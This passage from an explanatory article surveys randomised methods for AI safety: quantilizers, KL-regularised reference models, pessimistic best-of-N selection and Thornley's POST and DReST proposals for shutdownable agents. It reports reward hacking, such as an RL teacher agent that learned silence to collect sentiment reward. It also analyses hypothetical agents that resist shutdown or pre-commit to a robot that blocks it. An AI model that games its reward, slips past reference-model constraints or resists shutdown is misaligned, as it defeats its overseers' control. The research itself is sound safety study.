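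Everitt and colleagues give a case where no amount of randomness in the choice of action helps. An agent has 100 actions. One leads to a state with a true reward just below 1. The other 99 lead to a state where a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1, although the true reward is 0. A uniform random move leads to the faulty state 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's deliberate moves go there too, so epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration both end up there almost all the time. An agent that drew evenly between the two states, instead of among the 100 actions, would collect about half the available true reward, so the benefit of randomising depends on which options the agent draws from.

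### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor designed a more careful draw at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of that work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which is a set of probabilities over actions that the makers trust. It might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. The agent then works like this:

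1. It sorts the actions by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$, such as 0.1.
3. It divides those probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to 1, and draws one action.

If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps only the part of that action's probability that falls inside the cut-off. Here are some invented figures for a trading agent with $q = 0.1$.

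| Action | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a crash and bet on it | 500 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Study a company closely and buy | 12 | 4% | 40% |
| Follow a good analyst | 8 | 10% | 59.999% |
| Buy an index fund | 6 | 50% | 0 |
| Act on a rumour | 1 | 35.9999% | 0 |

A maximiser would trigger the crash every time. The quantilizer does so once in 100,000 decisions and otherwise takes one of the two best actions that human traders regularly take. Its average score is 9.6, compared with 4.6 for the base distribution. Raising the crash's score from 500 to 5 million would not make the quantilizer more likely to choose it, because the quantilizer uses scores only to rank the actions.

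With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions with nonzero base probability. The agent can approximate $q = 0.1$ without a full list of actions by drawing 10,000 from the base distribution, sorting them, and picking one of the best 1,000 at random.

### Why hidden costs rise by at most 1/q

Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the score leaves out. Let $D(a)$ be the action's base probability and $Q(a)$ its probability in the quantilizer's draw. An action gains probability only when the agent divides by $q$, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action, and therefore

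$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when $q$ is 0.1, and at most 100 times when $q$ is 0.01. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the designers don't have to foresee it, but they do have to be confident that the base distribution causes little of it.

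Suppose the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one disaster is up to $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10 per cent. Imitating the base distribution for 1,000 decisions would carry a risk of 0.1 per cent.

A quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score possible for a given guarantee of safety. Suppose a strategy takes some action $t$ times as often as the base distribution does. If all the hidden harm lies in that action, the strategy's expected harm is $t$ times the base distribution's. A designer who wants to limit the multiple to $1/q$, whatever the hidden harm turns out to be, must therefore keep every action's probability to at most $D(a)/q$. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by giving the top-scoring action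 as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The same argument explains why the agent has to draw at random. An agent that always takes one action raises that action's probability to 1, and if the base probability was one in a million, the loss might be a million times the base distribution's. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions still settles on a single action. Where the possible actions form a continuum, its worst-case loss has no limit.

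The averaging proof still applies to the makers' true values, but nobody knows which single action would beat the draw. The hidden cost is like the thief in the guard's problem, because the guarantee has to hold even if the cost falls where it would do the most harm. Everitt and colleagues concede that randomising would achieve nothing if errors in the reward were scattered at random. In their examples, though, the errors are in exactly the states the agent tries hardest to reach.

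### When the trade is worth making

The proof assumes that the score leaves out harms but not benefits. Carey drops that assumption, so an action's true value is its proxy score $U$ plus a hidden part that may be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, in which the hidden part averages no worse than $-k$. The best available guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

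| What the score may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizer: its average score minus $k/q$ |
| Harms up to $c$, benefits of any size | Maximiser (top score minus $c$) or imitator (base score minus $k$), whichever is higher |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitator: base score minus $k$ |

Hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the demonstrations. Suppose half of a company's usual decisions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000. The hidden effects average to zero, so $k$ is zero and the demonstrations look safe. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ loses 1,000 every time.

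Even where only harms are hidden, a smaller $q$ isn't always better. Suppose the crash in the trading example does 100,000 points of damage and has a base probability of one in a million, so $k$ is 0.1. After subtracting expected damage, imitation is worth about 4.5 points per decision, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ about 8.6, and one with $q = 0.04$ about 9.5. At $q = 0.01$ the value falls to about 2, because the agent already chooses the close study nearly every time at $q = 0.04$, and a smaller $q$ only raises the risk of a crash. If scores hardly varied among ordinary actions, there would be no reason to move away from imitation.

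So quantilizing suits a fairly narrow job in which doing somewhat better than people is enough and the makers have put everything that matters into the score or the demonstrations. The last row of the table better describes an autonomous system with a wide range of tasks, since its ordinary actions may have large effects of both kinds that nobody has measured.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scoring rules. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line on the right but earned points for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards. A pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these scores stayed on the right-hand hill in the first task, fell over in the second and trapped the ball in the third. The quantilizers learned by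 imitating the highest-scoring human recordings, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but much less well against plain imitation. Only the robot with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation, in a task where people who leaned further forwards also tended to hop better. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, even though one of these, pinball, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. This is partly because a network trained on a few hundred recordings only approximates the draw in the proof. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, one participant described training a quantilizer as an open problem.

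### Where a safe base distribution could come from

A uniform distribution over everything a machine can do is easy to specify, but nobody has grounds for trusting it. Suppose one in 50 random settings of the valves in a chemical plant causes a leak. At $q = 0.01$ the bound is 100 times that rate, or 200 per cent, so it gives no protection. If leaks raise the measured output, the top 1 per cent of settings could consist entirely of leaks.

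The base distribution is usually taken from predictions of human behaviour. But a good model of one person in one situation may predict a single action with near certainty. If it gives that action a probability of 99.9 per cent, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one in ten chance of choosing anything else, so it mostly imitates the person. If the model is poor, the spread of its predictions reflects its own errors more than the range of things people do. A possible remedy is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or a word the person has just read, and pool the predictions. This works as long as the details really don't matter. The temperature of the room, for example, can matter, because a colder room gives the person a good reason to put on a jacket.

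Rare disasters are also hard to measure. Three thousand demonstrations without a disaster show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At $q = 0.01$, that guarantees only that disasters occur in at most about one in ten decisions. To justify a rate of one in a million, the makers would need about three million demonstrations without a disaster, or some other reason to believe it.

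The cap on harmful actions applies equally to brilliant ones. If people would propose a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will propose it at most once in ten million. MIRI presents this as a compromise, since limiting extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of a very capable system along with the risks.

### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor $1/q$ can apply again at every step. If a harmful plan needs three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in 100, a person would complete it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may take each step ten times as often and so complete the plan once in 1,000 attempts, and one with $q = 0.01$ might complete it every time.

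Actions that are harmless alone can also add up to harm. A trader who buys a share one day does no damage, but an agent that makes the same purchase a thousand times may move the market. A base distribution built from single days would not reflect this cumulative effect.

The agent can avoid the repeated multiplication by drawing a whole plan at once. The factor $1/q$ then applies only once, but the base distribution has to cover complete plans, and the agent improves far less per step. To keep the overall factor to 100 across 1,000 separate decisions, an agent could multiply probabilities by only $100^{1/1000} \approx 1.005$ at each, which means a $q$ of about 0.995 and is close to pure imitation. A plan might also include building a maximiser to do the job, and the bound keeps that unlikely only if such plans are rare in the base distribution.

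### When the reward signal is faulty

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that has no human demonstrations, only a reward signal that is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that its reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the maximum reading.

They first prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the faults. Every possible world has a mirror world in which all true rewards are reversed but different faults produce the same sensor readings. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot, for example, can't rule out that the shower reading is true and the reward for baking cakes is the fault.

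They then assume that at most $m$ of the $S$ states have faulty readings, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common: at least half are worth half the maximum reward or more, at least a tenth are worth nine tenths, and so on. Their simple quantilizer visits every state, picks one uniformly from those with a reading of at least $\delta$, and stays there. At least $(1-\delta)S$ states reach the threshold and at most $m$ of them are faulty, so the average true reward per step is at least

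$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)S}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/S}$, which limits the average regret per step to $1 - (1 - \sqrt{m/S})^2$. The agent loses at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward if 0.1 per cent of the states are faulty, and at most about 53 per cent if 10 per cent are. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary maximiser can lose nearly all of it, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for the faults.

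A small experiment used a grid of 25 squares. One square had a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0, and either one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, the average true rewards were:

| Agent | One good square | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
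| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer's averages hide differences between runs, because in each run it picks a square at random and tries to stay there. With four good squares and one faulty one, it should pick a good one four times in five and average 0.72, and the results come close to that. With one good square and one faulty one, it should average 0.45, but the version with a threshold of 0.8 scored far below that.

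The method also requires the agent to visit every state before choosing, which would be fatal in a world with traps. In most real tasks, an agent can't collect rewards by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Drawing at random from the highest-scoring policies may not help, since they may all be different routes to the same shower. Everitt and colleagues propose a version that first separates policies by where their reward comes from, but it has to estimate the value of every policy, and they don't consider it practical.

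### Aiming for a target

A designer can also give the agent a target range instead of a quantity to maximise. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this target an aspiration, and their agent chooses so that its expected total falls within the range.

Suppose an irrigation agent should deliver 20 litres on average. If it opens the main valve now, it will deliver between 24 and 40 litres in total, depending on what it does later. If it opens the small valve, it will deliver between 5 and 18. Neither range includes 20, so the agent mixes them. It plans to finish with 24 litres if it opens the main valve and 18 if it opens the small one, and it opens the main valve with a probability of one third:

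$$\tfrac13 \times 24 + \tfrac23 \times 18 = 20.$$

After the draw, the agent adopts the matching target for the rest of the run and repeats the calculation at each step. As long as its model of the world is right, its expected total is exactly what the designer asked for. The same method handles several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. A designer could also require at least a 95 per cent chance of success instead of the highest possible chance, so the agent need not take extreme precautions for the last few per cent.

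An extreme plan can still have the right average. Flooding the field with 20,000 litres once in 1,000 runs, and delivering nothing otherwise, also averages 20 litres. Dima and colleagues therefore use the agent's remaining freedom of choice to make it safer. The agent can favour actions that keep the total predictable, avoid states from which a malfunction could cause chaos, or stay close to a default policy. The researchers advise against maximising any of these measures, because that could bring back the original problem, and instead suggest a random draw weighted towards the safer actions.

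They also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, since a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That is true only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, and without a trusted base distribution the designer has to argue separately that they are. Their guarantee covers the measured quantities and includes nothing like the $1/q$ limit on hidden costs. It is also limited to small worlds where the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, although they report early signs that learning agents can use the method too.

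### Best-of-N sampling and reference models

Developers of language models already use two methods that resemble quantilizing. One is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, a reward model (a second model trained to judge quality) scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the $N$, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its probability under the original model. Best-of-N therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$. If the model writes something disastrous once in a million answers, best-of-512 returns it at most about once in 2,000. The bound is useless for common errors. If a model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the bound at $N = 4$ is 120 per cent. The true limit is about 76 per cent, the chance that at least one of four independent answers is wrong.

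The other method applies during reinforcement learning. Developers keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The usual measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

in units called nats. If training maximises the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the ideal result is

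$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the temperature formula again, with the reference model as the starting point. Unlike a quantilizer's draw, it depends on how large the scores are. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a flawed answer scores 2 points more than all the others. The formula multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so if its reference probability was one in a million, its new probability is more than 99 per cent.

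A fixed limit on the divergence is safer than a fixed penalty but weaker than a quantilizer's cap, because it limits an average over actions rather than each action's probability. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to at most one in ten million. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action about 25 per cent of the time.

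### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference model that only predicts how trusted people behave. They point out that the penalty keeps the agent close to the prediction, which may differ from what those people do. If people never do a certain thing but the reference model gives it a 1 per cent chance, the agent can do it 1 per cent of the time without penalty.

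A careful predictor will make many such errors in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions well. A second program makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, and from then on it predicts actions that bring nearly the maximum reward.
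2. The second program is only slightly longer. If it needs 30 extra bits, it starts with about a billionth of the first program's weight.
3. Until the event happens, no data can change that ratio, since both programs have made identical predictions.
4. When the event happens, the agent can start maximising. The whole departure costs it at most about $\ln 2^{30}$, or 21 nats, however long it runs.

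More demonstrations hardly help, because they don't show what people would do after something unprecedented. They only make simple unprecedented events harder to find, and that effect grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. Limiting the total variation distance, another common measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, would be worse, because even with a perfect model of people, only the actions that maximise the score would gain probability.

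Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference model. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could depart from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats. They built this limit into the agent after a fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral had failed, because the agent either found a rewarding trick that made the penalty negligible or, with a larger penalty, learned nothing.

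The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty turns use few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these rewards. They diverged from Mixtral's predictions mostly in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty turns.

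When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so they advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

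The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to steer a model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 30, 20 and 0 per cent, it gets zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, no action gets more probability than the trusted person would give it. Limiting divergence from this predictor therefore limits divergence from the person, and a quantilizer that used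 it as a base distribution would keep its $1/q$ bound relative to the person. The chance of asking for help falls to zero over time. But nobody had a practical way to compute such a predictor in 2024, and Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to substitute a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible.

### Pessimism in best-of-N

A kind of pessimism that needs less computation corrects the scores and leaves the base distribution unchanged. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's reward score and returns the answer with the highest result. Some exploration methods use the same kind of error as a bonus, to draw an agent towards the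 unfamiliar.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, for $N$ from 1 to 512. The network learned only from answers to training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any $N$, followed by the percentage at $N = 512$.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
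|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, more samples eventually made the answers worse, and on BigBench-Hard they became almost always wrong. For example, a long, orderly but wrong solution to a laundry problem ranked first of 1,000 by reward score and 996th after the correction. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first.

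Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole distribution close to the original model is too conservative, because it holds back good unusual answers as well as bad ones. Their own method has a related weakness, since it treats unfamiliarity as a sign of error. A wrong answer in a familiar style would get little or no penalty. On the two harder tests, selecting the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that using the reward scores did more harm than good there. The final selection is also deterministic, so only the production of candidates is random, and the only guarantee for rare disasters is still the factor of $N$.

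## Random choice between shutdown times

If an agent is pursuing the wrong objective, people can limit the damage by switching it off, provided the agent lets them. Most objectives give it some reason to resist. An agent that wants paperclips can make more of them in ten hours than in five, so it gains by delaying shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to remove this motive by training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. The agents learn to choose at random between a shorter run and a longer one, and then to do their best within the run they chose.

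A trajectory is a complete possible run of an agent, and its trajectory-length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. An agent that scores every trajectory on a single scale will rarely be neutral between two lengths. Suppose it scores a five-hour run and a ten-hour run at 10 each. Adding one paperclip to the longer run makes the agent prefer that run, and it may then resist shutdown, while adding one to the shorter run instead may lead it to seek shutdown. Thornley cites two theorems to this effect, both of which assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two trajectories it either prefers one or values them equally.

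Thornley drops that assumption and asks for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A POST agent that wants paperclips prefers making nine paperclips to seven in a ten-hour run, and five to three in a five-hour run. It has no preference between nine in ten hours and five in five hours, and it would still have none if the nine became a million. No single scale can represent these preferences, because nine and a million paperclips in ten hours would both have to rank equal to five in five hours, yet the agent prefers a million to nine. People have milder versions of such incomplete preferences. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips,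 but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

Here, "preference" describes only how an agent behaves, whatever its motives. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The averaging proof doesn't count against random choice between lengths, because it requires a common scale for comparing them, which a POST agent doesn't have.

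### Why the agent wouldn't toss a coin about resisting

Random choice between shutdown times seems dangerous because an agent that saw "resist" and "allow" as two such times would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a real-world agent never chooses between fixed shutdown times. It chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible trajectories. An agent that resists shutdown may fail, and people may change their minds about shutting down an agent that doesn't resist. Both actions therefore leave every trajectory length possible and differ only in how likely they make each one. According to Thornley, a competent agent has to see its choices this way. If it ever gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept any bet against that length, however bad the terms.

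For choices between lotteries, the goal is Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory-lengths. For example, if the paperclip agent knows that people want to switch it off, and resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip, Neutrality implies that it won't resist.

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average paperclips |
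|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run lasts one step or two, so in use it allows shutdown every time, even though it chose randomly between lengths in training.

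### The proof and its conditions

POST alone doesn't imply Neutrality. Thornley adds several conditions and expects competent agents to meet them without special training.

The proof begins by extending POST from single trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same possible trajectory lengths. For lotteries with no possible lengths in common, the condition of Negative Dominance is enough. It requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A POST agent has no preferences between trajectories of different lengths, so it can't prefer either lottery.

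The proof needs two more conditions to cover lotteries that share some lengths but not all. Acyclicity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness requires that if the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it has them in the clearest cases, where one lottery gives a better outcome in nearly every state of the world and a worse one in none. The proof then constructs a series of clear cases in which these preferences would form a circle. In a simplified version, the agent wants money for its user, there are three equally likely states, and two out of three counts as "nearly every".

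| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$3, short run | \$3, short run | \$3, short run |
| B | \$2, short run | \$2, short run | \$5, long run |
| C | \$1, short run | \$4, long run | \$4, long run |
| D | \$3, long run | \$3, long run | \$3, long run |
| E | \$5, short run | \$2, long run | \$2, long run |
| F | \$4, short run | \$4, short run | \$1, long run |

A is better than B in the first two states, and in the third the agent has no preference because the lengths differ. Likewise, B is better than C in two states, C than D, D than E, E than F, and F than A. The agent would have to prefer each option to the next, and F to A, which Acyclicity forbids. It therefore has no preferences between lotteries of this kind. With more states, the same construction works for any stricter reading of "nearly every".

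Under the next condition, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, an agent with no preference between several lotteries won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. In Thornley's example, an ice-cream shop gives away free cones, and customers spin a wheel to pick the flavour. The server will bias the wheel for a dollar, but a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay. Suppose the shop also lets customers choose a flavour directly on Mondays but makes them use the wheel on Tuesdays. Someone who spins the wheel on Monday and bribes the server on Tuesday is paying for influence over the flavour that they could have had for free on Monday.

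Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. An agent that gives something up for such a shift could get the same shift without giving anything up, by adjusting the probabilities in its own random choices, so it has a better policy available by its own preferences. They also expect ordinary training to discourage the behaviour. For example, an agent sent to fetch coffee would waste its user's money if it bribed the barista to hand it the right-hand one of two identical cups, and training would penalise that.

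Neutrality follows from the condition on costly shifts and the extension of POST to lotteries. It implies that the agent never resists shutdown if two more assumptions hold. The first, Maximality, is that the agent never takes an option when it prefers another available one, and that it chooses at random among the remaining options. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this second assumption is nearly always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

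### Where the argument has gaps

An agent can sometimes resist shutdown without using any extra resources. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only off switch. Thornley proposes providing several ways to switch the agent off, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

In a harder case, an agent that resists shutdown and is still running takes this as a sign of its own power, and so expects to make ten paperclips in the second step instead of two. Resisting is then worse if the run lasts one step (0 paperclips against 1) but better if it lasts two (10 against 3), and Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, which in Thornley's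 example raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

Neutral agents can also have reason to commit in advance. In another example, an agent is about to see a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent makes nothing in the third step. If it lands heads, the agent could make \$3 in that step, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads.

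| Plan | Tails: \$2, late shutdown | Heads: \$2, early shutdown | Heads: \$5, late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Build the robot | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both plans earn \$2 given early shutdown. Given late shutdown, building nothing averages \$2.50 and building the robot averages \$3.33, because the robot increases the share of late shutdowns that follow heads. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free. The agent won't pay to resist once it has seen the coin, so the problem arises only if it can bind itself beforehand. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly, like resistance itself, and considers the problem minor in practice. But any cost would make the robot worse given early shutdown, and Neutrality would then rule out neither plan.

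### A reward for varying the length

Under an ordinary reward, an agent does best by always choosing whichever length brings more. Thornley and his co-authors designed a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same task many times in a row, and each repetition is a mini-episode. In mini-episode $i$, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(\ell)\,-\,\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

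Here $\ell$ is the length the agent chooses this time, $N_i(\ell)$ is the number of times it has chosen that length before, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent's score is $c$ and the best possible score for that length is $m$, so $c/m$ is 1 when the agent does as well as it can. The other factor is below 1 if the agent has chosen that length more than $1/k$ of the time so far, and above 1 if it has chosen it less often than that.

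With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always scores the maximum earns 1 on its first run, whichever length it chooses. If that run is long, a second long run earns 0.95 and a short one earns 1.05. After three long runs, a fourth earns 0.85 and a short one earns 1.17.

The agent can't observe or remember which mini-episode it is in, so it has to choose between the long and short runs with the same probabilities every time. Over 64 mini-episodes, always choosing the long run earns about 19 in total, while tossing a fair coin each time earns about 67 on average. As with the absent-minded driver, the random draw makes up for a lack of memory. An agent that could count would earn about 102 by choosing the long run 32 times and then the short run 32 times.

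Thornley and colleagues present a proof that the best policy under this reward always chooses each length equally often. Direct calculation gives the same result for 32 mini-episodes with $\lambda = 0.9$, but not for 64. With 64, choosing one length 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent averages 67.6, slightly more than the 66.9 for an even split. By the end of a long series, the bonus for choosing a mostly neglected length is large enough to outweigh the reward lost by neglecting it. The best policy is still random, but it becomes more lopsided as the series gets longer, so designers have a reason to keep the series short.

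### Coins and delay buttons

To test the reward, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents on small grids. In their main example, an agent has four steps to collect coins, and it can gain four more by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach in the short run is worth 2, and the best in the long run is worth 3. They scored each policy $\pi$ on two measures, which they write in capitals to distinguish them from the ordinary words:

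$$\text{NEUTRALITY}(\pi) = -\sum_{\ell} P_\pi(\ell)\log_2 P_\pi(\ell), \qquad \text{USEFULNESS}(\pi) = \sum_{\ell} P_\pi(\ell)\,\frac{E_\pi[C \mid \ell]}{\max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}[C \mid \ell]}.$$

NEUTRALITY measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for a 50–50 split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. USEFULNESS compares the coins $C$ that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

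After 131,072 mini-episodes, the DReST agents averaged 0.995 on NEUTRALITY and 0.900 on USEFULNESS. Agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and 0.936, and pressed the button nearly every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then went for the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

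The formula divides by the best possible score for each length, which nobody will know exactly for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out that division in one experiment, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's from 0.01 to 100. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, meaning the agents still chose the less likely length at least about one time in nine. Designers can therefore use a rough estimate of the best score. A smaller $\lambda$ should make the method tolerate larger errors in that estimate.

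These agents were lookup tables, each trained and tested on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested the networks on new grids.

| Training | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
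| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

To the researchers' surprise, DReST raised USEFULNESS on the new grids by 11 per cent with PPO and 17 per cent with A2C. On the training grids, the agents with the ordinary reward had done better. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice, as other kinds of noise in training can, kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

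### Language models that can buy time

Cullen and colleagues also tested language models. They revised this part of the paper in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results. A model that always picks the first option on a list will look random if the experimenters keep shuffling the list. They reran the experiments with larger models, randomised the order of the options and had the models reason briefly before answering.

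The rerun used four models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The training set had 2,048 prompts, each about a task such as analysing data for an economist. In one prompt, the model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoiding the other two. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, which served as the series of mini-episodes. Cullen and colleagues trained each model five times from different seeds, and did the same with an ordinary reward for comparison.

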